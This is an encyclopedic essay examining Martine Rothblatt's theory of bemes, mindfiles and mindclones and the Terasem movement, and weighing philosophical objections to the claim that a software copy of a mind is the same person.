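# Bemes and personal identity in the writings of Martine Rothblatt and the Terasem movement

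## What a beme is

A beme is the smallest unit of a person's being, such as a single memory, mannerism or belief. The American lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt coined the word in 2006, on the model of "gene" and "meme", as part of a theory about how people might survive the death of their bodies. She holds that a person is a pattern of bemes, that a computer can store the pattern, and that software running on enough of that pattern would be the same person.

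Rothblatt created the satellite radio service SiriusXM and founded the biotechnology company United Therapeutics. She and her wife, Bina, also founded Terasem, a social movement inspired by Octavia Butler's *Parable* novels. Terasem promotes greatly extending human life through nanotechnology and "personal cyberconsciousness", roughly a person's mind running on a computer. One of its four tenets is that death is optional. The lecture in which Rothblatt introduced the beme appeared in Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*, which was still publishing new issues in 2026.

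### Three definitions in four years

Rothblatt (2006) gave that lecture, "On Genes, Bemes, and Conscious Things", at a Stanford University conference on human enhancement and human rights in May 2006. She described bemes as "fundamental, transmissible, mutate-able units of beingness". Her examples were a smile, the memory of a first bike ride, a love of lasagna and an element of someone's paranoia. She sorted bemes into seven kinds: mannerisms, personality, recollections, feelings, beliefs, attitudes and values. The list hardly changes in her later writing.

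Two years later, in *Are we Transbemans yet?*, Rothblatt (2008) adapted the word from "morpheme", the linguist's term for the smallest unit of meaning ("unhappy" has two, "un-" and "happy"). By analogy, a beme is the smallest unit of someone's essential nature or character, such as the image of one's mother, a leaning towards honesty or the way one smiles. She added that a beme can produce behaviour as a gene produces proteins, and that it can replicate, combine with other bemes or mutate.

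In her February 2010 blog essay *What Family Would Conscious Mindclones Have?*, Rothblatt changed the definition of a beme again, to the smallest transmissible unit of consciousness. Bemes had been transmissible from the start, but the reference to consciousness was new, and the definition now covered much more. Each lasting conception that someone has of their mother is a separate beme, and so is each pattern that links those conceptions. Emotions are also bemes, since Rothblatt considers an emotion to be a pattern among conceptions.

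This is a bigger change than it looks. Other people can observe a unit of character, such as a smile or a love of lasagna, but they have to infer a link between two ideas in someone's head from what the person says and does. "Consciousness" is also a much stronger word than "character", since a good biographer can capture a subject's character without anyone supposing that the book is conscious. If bemes are units of consciousness by definition, copying them sounds like copying a conscious mind before Rothblatt has argued that it is. She does say in each of the three texts that bemes need suitable software before they amount to a mind, but the definition still makes the step from bemes to a mind look smaller than it is.

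### Gene, meme and beme

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined "meme" in 1976 for a unit of culture that passes from one mind to another, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a fashion in clothes. Rothblatt's example is the idea that war is bad, which can mutate into "war is always bad" or even "war is good" as it spreads. She allows that a few bemes may be very specific memes, but most are too personal to be memes.

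| | Gene | Meme | Beme |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it specifies | A body, through a four-letter chemical code | An element of a culture | A mind, through a digital code of ones and zeros |
| Example | A gene for growth | "War is bad" | The memory of a first bike ride |
| How it spreads | From parents to children, over generations | From person to person, by telling or showing | From person to computer, by recording, and then between computers |
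| Shared or individual | Largely common to the species | Common to a culture | Highly individual |

The analogy between bemes, genes and memes is weakest on how they spread. Genes and memes replicated long before anyone named them. A memory of a first bike ride normally stays with one person. That person can describe it, but the listener then remembers only a story, and the original memory disappears when its owner dies. Rothblatt calls bemes transmissible, but they would become transmissible in the way genes are only if machines could store and run them, which would take technology that she expects but does not yet have.

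Three more terms extend the parallel with genetics. Beme Neural Architecture, or BNA, is the organised set of bemes that specifies a mind, as DNA specifies a body. The bemone is the complete set of a person's bemes, by analogy with "genome". Bemeotides, which correspond to the nucleotides of DNA, are the sights, sounds and other sensory stimuli that trigger a particular beme.

A beme can be a "smallest" unit and still have parts, as a morpheme does. A morpheme consists of sounds that mean nothing by themselves, and a single visual cue is presumably no part of anyone's character by itself. Rothblatt is less consistent about what a beme corresponds to in the genome. In 2006 she compared "millions of bemes" to our billions of base pairs, the paired chemical units that make up DNA. In 2010 she compared the beme to a whole gene and the bemeotide to a base pair. Humans have about three billion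 base pairs but only some 20,000 protein-coding genes, so the analogy doesn't indicate how many bemes to expect.

### A species defined by bemes

Rothblatt (2006) used "beman" and "transbeman" interchangeably for any being with human thought patterns that also meets the biological definition of life, whether in flesh or through electronics. Her examples include *Homo sapiens*, other primates, and Mike, the self-aware computer in the novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*. By 2008 she distinguished the two terms. A beman arises from human BNA, as a human arises from human DNA, while a transbeman is partly human and partly beman, like anyone who keeps a large part of their life on a computer. Her 2014 book *Virtually Human* narrowed "beman" again to mean, in The Escapist's summary, a new digital consciousness that someone creates from scratch or that two or more software minds produce together.

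*Persona creatus* is Rothblatt's name for a species that would include all of these beings. Biologists commonly define a species as a set of organisms that can interbreed, and in the 2008 paper she argues that people will be able to interbreed through bemes. They would blend the mannerisms, memories and values of two or more people in a computer, add software that turns the blend into a mind, and grant the result legal personhood. She thinks bemes already matter more to us than genes do, a view she sums up in the slogan "the beme is mightier than the gene". Her reason is that most people are closest to a spouse or a best friend, with whom they share no special ancestry, and that the two are held together by their appreciation of each other's character.

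The point about marriage is fair, but it concerns what people love in each other, which doesn't determine their species. People also love dogs for their character. The real case for *persona creatus* is political, and Rothblatt is open about this. Rothblatt (2006) prefers "transbeman" to "transhuman" because she thinks the more familiar word sets the enhanced against those left behind. In 2008 she argues for redrawing the species boundary to avoid a clash between flesh-based and machine-based minds, and adds that society would gain from the change even if machine consciousness turned out to be impossible. That is a respectable argument for adopting a more inclusive word. But Rothblatt also says that the redefinition would provide "an objective, scientific basis for maintaining a unified society", and a boundary drawn for the sake of unity can't also serve as independent scientific grounds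 for it.

### The trouble with counting

Geneticists can isolate, sequence and count genes. When Rothblatt asked how many bemes there are, she answered "I don't know" and suggested a research programme to find out. She spelled its name "Human Benome Project" in 2006, and it became the Human Bemone Project in 2008. Its aim is an organised list of every irreducible element under each of the seven headings.

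Rothblatt thinks the job is manageable. Anthropologists have already compiled lists of human beliefs, attitudes and values, psychologists have broken personality and emotion down into testable traits, and face-recognition software can help sort mannerisms. Recollections are harder, and she concedes that nobody could count them all, but she thinks the kinds of things people remember will fall into categories.

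That concession changes what a beme is. On the project's list, a beme would be an item that everyone shares, such as "earliest memories of mother". What a particular person remembers would be one possible state of that item, much as a gene comes in several variants. In the Stanford lecture, though, the memory of the first bike ride was itself the beme, and bemes were "highly individual".

Rothblatt needs both meanings of "beme". A species can share a common pool of bemes only if bemes are the blanks, but a theory of personal survival has to be about what fills them. One could keep "beme" for the blank and use another word for its state, as biologists do with "gene" and "allele". Any two people would then have much the same bemes, and a copy of someone would have to preserve the states of those bemes.

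A second problem, earlier raised against memes, is that bemes do not appear to be discrete. In the National Humanities Center's *Temes* (2010), the psychologist Susan Blackmore, who defends the idea of memes, lists their lack of discreteness among the classic objections to it. Love for one's mother, for example, could be one beme or thousands. Under the 2008 definition it seems to be one, on a par with the image of one's mother. Under the 2010 definition it is a pattern among many conceptions of her, each of them a beme, and the links between them are bemes as well. Someone with ten such conceptions has 45 possible pairs to link, and 1,013 possible groups of two or more. Rothblatt gives no rule for deciding which of these are separate patterns. It is also hard to see what observation could settle the number, since the person and their feelings would be the same whether we counted one beme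 or a thousand.

This leaves the theory's central idea mostly intact, because someone can believe that a person is a pattern of memory and character without believing that the pattern comes in natural pieces. Rothblatt's analogy with a compact disc suits this view better than her analogy with the gene. She points out in the 2008 paper that a compact disc reproduces a continuous sound from a finite number of digital bits. Engineers choose how finely to divide the sound, which had no such divisions beforehand. If bemes are like that, they are units of description, and the useful question is how fine the description has to be.

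Any claim that depends on a number of bemes requires a definition of what counts as one beme. Rothblatt asks what percentage of a person's bemes a conscious and faithful copy would need, and expects that this can be learned only by trial and error. Trial and error might show that a particular recording was good enough, but it could not yield a percentage without that definition.

If links between ideas are bemes, then a list of someone's memories and tastes, however long, leaves out a large part of the bemone.

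### From records to a software mind

A mindfile is a collection of digital records of one person's life and character, such as photographs, videos, diaries, messages and answers to questionnaires. Rothblatt (2008), in an article on how to test for a revived consciousness, calls mindfiles "reflections of consciousness", a phrase that usefully distinguishes the records from the bemes they capture. A video of someone smiling, for example, is a record of a beme, which is the way that person smiles. The Stanford lecture had conflated the two, treating the computer engineer Gordon Bell's digitising of his letters, photographs and phone calls as a direct recording of bemes.

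Mindware is hypothetical software that would reproduce a person's thoughts and feelings from a mindfile, the stored records of that person. Rothblatt writes in *What is Mindware?* that it would depend on a mindfile as a word processor depends on a text file. She assumes that thoughts and feelings are patterns among symbols. The symbol "apple", for instance, is linked in a person's mind to the look and taste of apples and to orchards and shops the person has known, and each link has a positive, negative or neutral feel. Mindware would work out these links and their strengths from the person's records and reproduce them, so that apples came up in conversation when that person would have mentioned them.

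Where a person's records ran out, mindware would interpolate, guess, or borrow general information about the person's culture, so some of the resulting bemes would come from other people. Ruben Novoa, vice president of Terasem Movement Transreligion, writes in Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2025) that no true mindware exists yet.

A mindclone is the software mind that mindware would produce from a person's mindfile, and the biological original is that person, living or dead. Rothblatt had the idea before she had the word "mindclone". In the text of the Stanford lecture published online as Rothblatt (2010), she describes a "bemex", a device that holds enough of someone's bemes, plus mindware, to act as their alter ego. She named it after the "memex", a memory machine that the engineer Vannevar Bush imagined sixty years earlier.

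Rothblatt (2006) expects society to replace brain death with an informational standard, under which an entity is alive as long as its bemes remain in organised form. This definition leaves unclear whether a mindfile on a disk, with no mindware to run it, counts as "organised" and therefore alive.

### Exactly similar, or one and the same

In *What Are Mindclones?* (2009), Rothblatt says that a mindclone and its original are the same person. "Same" has two meanings here, and much of the dispute about mindclones depends on which one is meant.

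Philosophers call two new copies of a paperback qualitatively identical because they are exactly alike. They are still two books, so tearing a page out of one leaves the other whole. Numerical identity means being one and the same thing, and something can change a good deal and still be the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* gives the example of a poker that is hot at one time and cold at another. The hot poker and the cold one are not exactly alike, but they are the same poker.

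In philosophy, personal identity is numerical identity applied to people. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) illustrates the problem with a ten-year-old and a fifty-year-old. The question is what makes them the same person, if they are, which is different from how anyone could tell. One well-known answer is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, belief, character and intention that link a mind at different times. The fifty-year-old may have forgotten nearly everything about being ten, but remembers being forty, and at forty remembered being thirty, and so on back to ten.

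Bemes by themselves measure only similarity. A person at ten and the same person at fifty may have few bemes in common, yet nearly everyone would count them as one person. A perfect mindclone on its first day would share practically all its bemes with its original, but people disagree sharply about whether the two are one person. To conclude that having the same bemes makes them the same person, Rothblatt needs the further premise that a person is their mind and that one mind can exist in two places at once.

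## Rothblatt's case that a mindclone is the same person

Rothblatt defends that premise in three essays she wrote between May 2009 and January 2011. All three are based on the idea that people are information. This idea is common among transhumanists, who want technology to free humans from limits such as ageing and death. Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, describes the reduction of the human mind to information as transhumanism's core argument.

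In an October 2009 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Rothblatt writes that a person's identity is made up of seven kinds of beme, from mannerisms to values, and goes wherever they go. The body is not among these constituents. In her view, brains have mattered so far because nothing else could hold the pattern of bemes. She compares a person who survives only as a mindclone to someone who has become paraplegic. Both have lost a great deal, but she thinks it would be wrong to call either of them dead.

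### One voice at both ends of the line

In *What Are Mindclones?*, Rothblatt compares a mind to a voice on the telephone. During a call, the caller's voice is in two places at once, and nobody finds this strange or thinks there are two voices. She expects people to become just as used to a mind being in two places.

The comparison with a telephone works best while the original is alive, because the listener hears the caller only while the caller is speaking. Rothblatt imagines a similar link between living people and their mindclones, who would normally synchronise a shared mindfile over high-speed connections. But she wants mindclones to outlive their originals, and a telephone can't carry a live voice after the caller has died. A recording can outlast the speaker, but we call it the speaker's voice rather than the speaker.

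When Rothblatt presents the idea at conferences, one or two people usually rush to the microphone to insist that a mindclone can't be the same person because it is not the same person. She replies that this is a tautology. She says her questioners assume that a person is their body. She thinks that a person is their mind, and that a mindclone has the same mind in a different body.

Rothblatt is right that the objection, as she reports it, is circular. But a critic can agree that a person is a mind and still say that copying a mind produces a second mind, exactly like the first. Replying to that critic that "it is the same mind" is as circular as the objection. Rothblatt comes closest to an argument when she writes that anyone who accepts that a mind can be duplicated has already accepted that a single identity can occur twice. That doesn't follow, since duplicating a key produces two keys.

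Other questioners ask whether she would let someone kill her in favour of her mindclone. Rothblatt answers that she likes her body quite a bit, but that if the mindclone could have one as good or better, she would be no worse off, "save for the trauma of the killing". Her answer is at least consistent with her theory, though few people who like the theory in the abstract would go as far.

She blames the resistance on lack of experience. In the October essay she points out that before Einstein, everyday experience wrongly suggested that light from a moving source travels faster, as a rock does when someone throws it from a moving train. Experience may mislead us about minds in the same way, since we have only ever encountered one mind per body. This is a good reason not to treat the intuition as decisive, but it gives us little reason to believe the opposite, because physicists could measure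 the speed of light, and Rothblatt describes no measurement that would distinguish one mind in two places from two similar minds.

### A cloud with no sharp edge

Rothblatt herself pictures identity as a "fuzzy cloud" that covers, to varying degrees, whatever places contain a person's bemes. On this view, if the cloud covers both a brain and a computer, there is no point in asking which is really the person. She kept this view in her 2014 book *Virtually Human*, where she wrote that identity exists wherever its cognitive and emotional patterns exist, in flesh or in software, and in varying degrees of completeness. Cabral (2025) quotes this statement in *Fé tecnófila, transreligião e tecnoimortalidade*, a study of Terasem as a religion.

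The cloud makes identity a matter of degree, which numerical identity normally isn't. A couple married for forty years share many recollections, attitudes and values, so each partner's cloud should also cover the other to a small degree. Rothblatt therefore needs a rule for how much of the pattern is enough for identity, and she bases it on how much of the pattern people lose in ordinary life.

We remember a small fraction of yesterday today and will remember less of it tomorrow, yet we treat one another as the same people throughout. Rothblatt adds that we don't doubt the identity of someone with amnesia or dementia, and that we begin to doubt it only in the final stages of Alzheimer's disease. In *How can a mindclone be an exact copy of a person's mind?* (2011), she cites the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who found over a century ago that people typically forget more than half of what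 they learn within an hour of learning it and retain only about a fifth after a few days. Bodies are no more constant than memories, and even identical twins differ in their immune systems, in the copying errors in their DNA and in the bacteria that live on them.

She also treats forgetting as part of who someone is. The psychologist William James observed that a person who remembered everything would be as badly off as one who remembered nothing, because recalling a stretch of time would take as long as the time itself. Every mind has to select, and people select differently, so one person can recite last week's sports scores while another has forgotten them by Monday. A mindclone should therefore have the original's most important memories, the ones that emotion or repetition fixed in place, and forget in roughly the same way as the original. Mindware would infer how the person forgets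 from the mindfile.

Rothblatt's criterion for being the same person is thus "a preponderance of common memories, emotions and patterns of thinking, selecting and forgetting". She puts no number on "preponderance", which ordinarily means more than half. She also describes the goal as a feeling of oneness, in which the mindclone is so similar that the original could say each of them is the other. This test is weaker than it sounds, because a mindclone with badly garbled memories would have no others to check them against. It could still feel that it was the original, and an original who had died could not correct it.

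To show that an imperfect copy can be good enough, Rothblatt tells the story of Aaron Lansky, who as a student set out to save Yiddish books from dumpsters. He and his friends collected over a million volumes in a decade. Many were falling apart, so he had them digitised, and readers could then order new printed copies. These were not the same as the worn originals, but Yiddish literature survived. Rothblatt says it would have survived even if Lansky had digitised only 98% of it.

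The story and the facts about forgetting convincingly answer people who demand a perfect copy, but not people who object to a mindclone's being a copy at all. Forgetting yesterday's lunch changes a person but doesn't create a second one. A literature has always existed in many copies, but whether a person can is the point in dispute, and if people are like single worn volumes, Lansky's method would preserve the text but not the person.

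### The proof that a = c

In the October essay Rothblatt also offers what she calls a proof. She lets *a* stand for a person's identity, *b* for the memories and characteristic thought patterns that define it, and *c* for the mindclone that reproduces them. If *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*, so the person is the mindclone.

She calls this rule the associative law, but she is using transitivity. If Ann is exactly as tall as Ben, and Ben is exactly as tall as Carl, then Ann is exactly as tall as Carl. The associative law is the rule that grouping makes no difference to a sum, for example (2 + 3) + 4 = 2 + (3 + 4). Her inference is valid despite the wrong name, because equality is transitive, but there is a problem with her premises.

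Rothblatt distinguishes the pattern in the brain from the pattern in the mindclone, so the full argument needs three equalities:

1. The person is the pattern in the brain.
2. The pattern in the brain is the pattern in the mindclone.
3. The pattern in the mindclone is the mindclone.

The first and last of these are the pattern theory itself, so the proof can't persuade anyone who doubts the theory. At one point she writes more cautiously that identity "derives from" the pattern, but that is too weak to show that a mindclone is the same person, because two separate cakes can derive from one recipe.

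The middle equality has a different problem. By Rothblatt's own account it is false, because no mindclone would have every memory of its original. She replies that the two patterns don't need a perfect one-to-one match and only have to be equivalent, by which she means close enough for suitable judges to see a continuity of identity. But being close enough, unlike being exactly the same, is not transitive. For example, Ann's height can be within an inch of Ben's, and Ben's within an inch of Carl's, while Ann and Carl differ by nearly two inches.

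The same thing can happen with bemes. Suppose a person has 100 bemes, a new mindclone shares 90 of them, and two minds are the same person if they share at least 80. Over the next ten years, the mindclone keeps 85 of its 100 bemes and replaces the other 15 with bemes the original never had.

| Comparison | Bemes in common | Same person, if 80 are enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Original and new mindclone | 90 | Yes |
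| New mindclone and the mindclone ten years later | 85 | Yes |
| Original and the mindclone ten years later | Between 75 and 85 | Perhaps not |

If all 15 of the replaced bemes came from the 90 that the mindclone shared with its original, only 75 would remain in common. If the mindclone lost bemes at random, an average of 76.5 would remain, which is also below 80. So the original would be the same person as the new mindclone, and the new mindclone the same person as the older one, but the original would not be the same person as the older one, which is impossible because identity is transitive.

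A different threshold wouldn't help. Two steps that each just meet a threshold of *t* out of 100 bemes can leave as few as 2*t* − 100 in common (or none, if *t* is below 50), which is less than *t* for any threshold below 100. If "preponderance" means 51, two steps could leave only two bemes in common. The same problem arises for any measure of similarity that accepts less than a perfect match, even if bemes can't be counted.

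### The reply from continuity

Rothblatt gives most of a good answer in the same essay when she writes, "Identity is a property of continuity." An adult is the same person as the teenager they were because their character and memories continued through the years between. In the 2011 essay, she writes that a mindclone will know its original the way a 30-year-old knows their 20-year-old self.

More precisely, the reply is that two minds belong to the same person if a chain of steps connects them, each of which passes the threshold. The original and the older mindclone then count as one person even if they share only 75 bemes, because the new mindclone connects them. This relation is transitive, because two such chains joined end to end form another, so the contradiction disappears. Psychological continuity theorists use the same kind of chain to explain why a fifty-year-old who has forgotten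 being ten is still the same person.

The repair requires a preponderance only between neighbours in the chain, so with a threshold of 80, five steps are enough to replace all 100 bemes. That may be acceptable over a long human life. But a technician could also edit a mindclone twenty bemes at a time until it matched some other living person, and every step would meet the threshold. Rothblatt would have to say either that the two people were one person or that only some kinds of change preserve a person, and explain which kinds. She imagines something similar herself, with mindclones visiting a "cyberpsychologist" to have their forgetfulness adjusted.

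She sometimes suggests instead that people change only on top of a "bedrock constancy". In her May 2009 essay, she imagines a friend seeing you after you have spent ten years in Ethiopia, and again after ten more in China. You have changed each time, but the friend still recognises you because, she says, nobody can entirely escape an established mind. If every stage of a person must contain the same fixed core of bemes, the relation is again transitive, and the technician's edits no longer preserve the person once they alter that core.

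But this requires saying what is in the core. In 2011 Rothblatt stresses "core memories", which people with severe amnesia can lose, yet she insists that such people are still themselves. She doesn't choose between keeping the chain and accepting that a person might end up with nothing in common with their earlier self, or keeping the core and accepting that some patients have ceased to exist.

On either version, the step from person to mindclone is unlike the others in the chain. A teenager becomes an adult by living in one brain, while a mindclone begins when someone runs mindware on a set of records. Ordinary ageing includes no such step, so it can't show that the step preserves a person.

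### When a pattern dies

If a person is a pattern, the person dies only when the pattern is lost. Under Rothblatt's informational standard, an entity lives as long as its bemes stay organised. Rothblatt (2006) presents this standard as the next change in how death is defined. Doctors defined death by the heart in the 1960s, and the brain-death standard was about thirty years old when she spoke.

Brain death is less settled than this history suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* describes the case of Jahi McMath, whom doctors declared dead in California in 2013 on neurological grounds and again in New Jersey in 2018 on circulatory and respiratory grounds. The dispute supports Rothblatt's case a little, since it shows that the line between life and death is partly a matter of law and convention. But it also suggests that many people who already doubt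 brain death would resist a definition much less tied to the body.

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle defends a criterion that sounds like Rothblatt's. According to his *Information-Theoretic Death*, a person is dead once the structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that nobody could recover them even in principle. He gives the example of someone who has a heart attack and is then cremated. On Rothblatt's definition, that person might still be alive if a mindfile held enough of their bemes. Merkle also asks only whether recovery is possible, and he calls a recoverable person "not dead". Rothblatt says "alive", which is a strange way to describe someone whose mindfile nobody is running.

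### What the Truths of Terasem say

*The Truths of Terasem*, the movement's creed, states that vicious people "will not be cyber-resurrected" because the ethics of cybernetic life forbids causing pain in data emulations of reality (Truth 3.4.4). The glossary defines cyber-resurrection as the state of beings who began in biological form and have become legally alive, functional and independent on an information-technology substrate. The rule assumes that a revived villain would be the same person, not a new and innocent being with the villain's memories.

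Novoa (2020), in *Reflections on the Truths of Terasem 3.4.4*, accepts the rule "without a doubt" but asks who would decide which people are vicious. Believers might leave the decision to the technological God that Terasem expects humanity to build. But that God would have to judge people by their mindfiles, in which bad people can lie. Novoa worries that a long-dead person's dishonest mindfile could produce a good emulation, and admits having no solution.

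Rothblatt's theory suggests that the liar would not have benefited from the lie. In her theory, values are part of a person's identity, so an emulation with different values is to that extent someone else, and the liar would have arranged the revival of the person they pretended to be.

Novoa also advises good people to leave painful memories out of their mindfiles. He compares values to a Christmas tree, which must be copied accurately, and memories to the decorations, which people can choose. This advice is hard to reconcile with Rothblatt's 2011 essay, in which the memories that matter most include those fixed by strong emotion, because grief and fear fix many such memories.

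In Cabral's account of Terasem's core beliefs, death is optional because nobody dies while enough information about them survives. People who have left enough data are in "cybernetic biostasis", a kind of suspended life, until future mindware revives those who want it. This settles the status of a mindfile with no software to run it, which the 2006 definition left unclear. But until mindware exists, nobody can tell whether a mindfile holds enough information, so under this definition nobody can tell whether the person who left it is dead.

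Other passages in the *Truths* go well beyond the pattern theory. Giulio Prisco, who joined Terasem in 2011, quotes several of them in Turing Church's *Terasem*, an online guide to the movement. The *Truths* open by saying that people are to consciousness as waves are to the ocean, each a passing manifestation of one collective reality. A wave is a pattern that moves through changing water, which fits Rothblatt's theory, but waves don't last. The *Truths* also say that the souls of our ancestors return when we emulate their lives and surroundings. Prisco takes this as a hint that even people who left no body, brain or mindfile may return. If so, a revived ancestor could be connected to the dead one only by resemblance, and the reply from continuity would no longer apply.

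Novoa quotes Rothblatt as saying that most statements in the book summarise established science, others follow logically from it, and the rest are "self-fulfilling prophecies", which will become true if people act to make them so. Legal recognition of mindclones could come about that way, but it is much less clear that acting on the belief that a mindclone is you could make that belief true.

Fred and Linda Chamberlain, who founded the cryonics organisation Alcor, propose to act on the belief by having their bodies frozen and letting their "cybertwins", software minds built from their bemes, decide whether and how to revive them (Chamberlain and Chamberlain 2011). They expect the cybertwins to "know and feel that they are 'us'". Even so, they would give a cybertwin this role only if it agreed, a condition that would be unnecessary if the cybertwin simply were its original. They also suggest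 first testing how well its personality matches, and they leave open whether, after the frozen brain is uploaded too, they would feel like one person again or like two closely linked ones.

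## Why others deny that a copy is the person

Many people who reject Rothblatt's theory agree with much of it. They think minds depend on nothing supernatural, and often that a computer could run one. The philosopher Patrick Hopkins, himself a transhumanist, told the physicist Mark Gubrud that he "would love to be uploaded", meaning to have his mind moved from his brain to a computer. But in 2010 Hopkins told a transhumanist conference at Harvard that uploading will not work.

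### Whether anything moves

According to The New Atlantis (2010), Hopkins began by noting that advocates of uploading speak of the mind as a thing that sits "in" a brain and can move to another container. A soul might move like that, but if a mind is a way of organising matter, nothing leaves the brain when a technician copies it. The copy consists of different matter and has a different history, so it is at most exactly like the original. Gubrud, who made a similar complaint in 2003, thinks that people now use words such as "pattern" and "essence" the way they used to use "soul".

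The legal philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, sets out the version of the argument that Hopkins later published. In this version, a transfer would require the mind to be separate from the brain, which materialists deny, so transhumanists, who are materialists, can't consistently believe in the transfer. Danaher replies that some materialists think of the mind as an abstract pattern, which other hardware could perhaps carry. He compares it to Dawkins's idea of the gene as a piece of information that stays the same through countless bodies. The comparison only partly helps Rothblatt, because a gene lasts as a type while every molecule that carries it perishes, and her critics think that people are like the molecules.

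A reader commenting on Fight Aging!'s *Mind Uploading at the International Journal of Machine Consciousness* objected that desktop computers now completely simulate old arcade machines, and nobody thinks this involves souls. That is true, but the simulation is still a different object from the original machine.

Rothblatt can dismiss much of the complaint about "transfer", because a mindclone needn't take anything away from its original. On her view, one mind comes to be in two places. Hopkins's other argument is a more serious problem for her view. Suppose a gunman says he is about to shoot you, but will first copy your mind into the next room. You might console yourself that you will wake up there. He makes the copy, but then says he was joking about the shooting. Sitting unharmed in your chair, you would hardly believe that you were in the next room. Sparing you did nothing to the copy,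 so if it isn't you now, it wouldn't have been you if he had fired.

Chalmers (2014) puts the argument more formally in *Mind Uploading*. A scan that leaves Dave's brain intact produces a second conscious being, DigiDave, alongside the biological BioDave. DigiDave is not Dave in this case, and destroying the brain wouldn't turn DigiDave into Dave, so uploading that destroys the brain doesn't preserve Dave either.

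Some philosophers answer that DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave is gone. Rothblatt thinks DigiDave is Dave either way. She would say that you are in both rooms from the moment the copy starts running. This is why she thinks she would lose little by being killed in favour of a mindclone with a good enough body.

Her answer avoids an awkward result that Olson describes in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*. Many philosophers accept a compromise in which psychological continuity preserves a person only when it doesn't branch. On that view, if Martians secretly scanned your brain and ran the copy, you would cease to exist mid-sentence without anyone noticing.

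But Olson describes a case that is harder for Rothblatt to explain. Kidnappers will scan his brain, run the copy on a computer, and then torture either the copy or him, whichever he chooses. Even if he were completely selfish, he would far rather they tortured the copy. On Rothblatt's theory he has no selfish reason for this preference, because the same person suffers either way. She could attribute the preference to our lack of experience with mindclones. But it seems unlikely to fade with experience, since the biological man would still feel none of the copy's pain.

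### Pattern or particular thing

Olson regards these puzzles as symptoms of a deeper problem. He holds that people are material things, probably organisms, and that a material thing can survive having all its parts replaced gradually but not all at once. He thinks you can't send a person by telegraph, just as you can't send a shoe. His view also answers the common argument that we already survive the replacement of our atoms, because they are never all replaced at once.

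The alternative is that a person literally is a pattern, and Olson explains how much this would solve. Two computers running the same pattern would contain one person, just as two printed volumes contain one *Moby-Dick*. He imagines that the British Wittgenstein Society has a scan of the philosopher's brain and wants to question a replica, to spare Wittgenstein himself from being questioned. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein himself back. Both would run the same scan in the same way. If people are patterns, both societies get Wittgenstein, and the British cannot get a mere replica.

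He rejects the view because patterns can't change. When someone moves a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs take on a new pattern, but the square hasn't become round. People do change, since they fall asleep, learn things and change their minds, so a person can be at most one instance of a pattern. Two computers with the same pattern would hold two separate instances of it.

This is a particular problem for Rothblatt, who insists that people change constantly. If the owners of two copies of *Moby-Dick* each rewrite a different chapter, they end up with two different texts. A mindclone and its original would likewise diverge as soon as they began to live apart.

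Rothblatt could still appeal to continuity, since the original and the mindclone are linked through their shared past. The person would then be like a river that divides. A river can be frozen in one channel and flowing in the other without contradiction, so one person might be asleep in a bed and awake in a computer. Olson describes a rival view, that there were two people all along who overlapped until the copy was made. Both views fit the facts, so to choose between them it helps to consider what we need the idea of a person for, such as deciding who owes a debt or who has died.

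### A split pair of eights

In *What Are Mindclones?*, Rothblatt holds that an original and a mindclone remain one person permanently, even if they stop synchronising and lead different lives. She compares their separation to a blackjack player splitting two eights and playing them as separate hands. She also compares their lasting identity to parenthood, which can't be undone, but a parent and a child are two people. Her own wording suggests two people as well when she writes that neither the original nor the mindclone will forget that "someone else with their same mind exists".

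Suppose Maria and her mindclone go separate ways in 2040. Five years later, Maria promises a dying friend that she will raise his daughter, then falls too ill to do it. If Maria and the mindclone are one person, the mindclone has made that promise too and must raise a child she has never heard of. We do hold people to promises they have forgotten, but those people once agreed to them, and the mindclone has done nothing since 2040 that resembles agreeing. Agreements between the two raise a similar problem. They will want to divide the house and the savings when they separate, but people can cancel promises to themselves at will, so if Maria and the mindclone are one person, either could cancel the settlement the next morning.

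Rothblatt has taken a position on who should be punished for a mindclone's crimes. Her blog essay *What If the Mindware Is Buggy* (2010) describes how a mindclone would get an official ID. After at least a year, the original would swear that the two share an identity, and a government agency would check the mindfile and mindware. Psychologists might also have to vouch for the pair, for example after a year of weekly meetings. The original would have to accept a share in any rewards or penalties the mindclone receives. Maria could therefore go to prison for a fraud that her mindclone secretly committed years after they parted.

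Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke discuss a remotely similar court case, in which a drunk driver, Robin Grimsley, said that her alternate personality, Jennifer, had been in control of the car without Robin's knowledge. The court held Grimsley responsible on the grounds that only one person was driving. This ruling supports Rothblatt less than it seems to, because the court counted one person where there was one body, and by that rule Maria and her mindclone are two people. A court could also punish a mindclone separately, whereas no one could have jailed Jennifer without jailing Robin.

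Crimes committed before the copying are easier for Rothblatt to deal with. The New Atlantis asks whether we could hold a copy responsible for a crime that it remembers but did not commit. Her answer is yes, and holding the copy responsible would at least stop criminals from escaping punishment by moving into a computer.

Rothblatt says that when either the person or the copy dies, their shared identity lives on. On this view, if Maria married in 2042 and dies in 2060, her husband is not a widower, because his wife is still alive in a computer, though she doesn't know his name. Everything Maria learned, felt and came to believe in the twenty years after the copy was made is gone. If people consist of their knowledge, feelings and beliefs, as Rothblatt's theory holds, that loss should matter a great deal.

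Rothblatt's essay also allows the original to end a badly malfunctioning mindclone painlessly. She writes that this wouldn't be murder, because the mindclone is part of the original's identity. But the mindclone in her example "diverges from the identity of its creator", so she treats it as different enough to justify ending it while still counting it as the same person. She adds that original and mindclone may each do with the other what they may do with themselves, which seems to give the mindclone the same power over the original. In the same essay she predicts that society won't tolerate the killing of uncertified software minds that beg for their lives, but a certified mindclone could also beg. Rothblatt later told The Daily Dot that she hoped her book would help "cyber-conscious people" get human rights "right away", but a right to life gives a mindclone little protection if its original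 can waive it.

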